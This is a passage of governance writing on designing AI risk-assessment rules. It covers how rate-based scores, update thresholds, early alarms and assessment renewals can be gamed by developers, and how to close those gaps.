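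**Penalising safety fixes.** Suppose a developer improves its filters every week and cuts the chance of a serious leak from 8 per cent a year to 2 per cent. If the speed rating measures only the size of the change in risk, this developer gets a 3, while a rival that has left its risk at 8 per cent gets a 1. Only a rising risk should add to the score. A falling risk shouldn't earn an extra discount, because the lower level already reflects the improvement, and a discount for expected progress would give developers credit for improvements they haven't made yet. Assessors also need to rate each harm separately, since a fix that prevents leaks could make fraud easier.

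**Splitting up updates.** If a developer has to carry out a full assessment whenever an update adds more than 10 points on a hacking test, it could release four updates of 8 points each and gain 32 points without an assessment. Comparing each update with the last fully assessed version would prevent this, because the second update would bring the total gain to 16 points and trigger an assessment. The rule shouldn't discourage small updates, since they make it easier to find the cause of a problem and undo it. Counting updates would discourage them, because developers would have a reason to save up urgent fixes for one large release.

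**Alarms at harmless levels.** An annual risk that rises from one in a million to one in 100,000 has grown tenfold, but it may still be negligible. To avoid raising an alarm too early, a framework can estimate how long the risk will take to reach a set limit. With a limit of one in 1,000, a risk of one in 100,000 will take two years to reach it if it grows tenfold a year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month. This works better than ignoring the rate below a certain level, which might let a very fast rise go unnoticed for too long.

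Including rate in a risk score can discourage better testing. A developer that finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities will record a rise in capability even if the model hasn't changed. If that rise counts against the developer, it has a reason to keep using weaker tests. The remedy is to retest the old version with the new method and calculate the rate from the two comparable results. The current score should still go up, because the model was more capable than the developer had thought.

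Expiry dates can fail too, if managers renew assessments without looking at anything new. A renewal should require at least one new measurement and approval from someone outside the product team.
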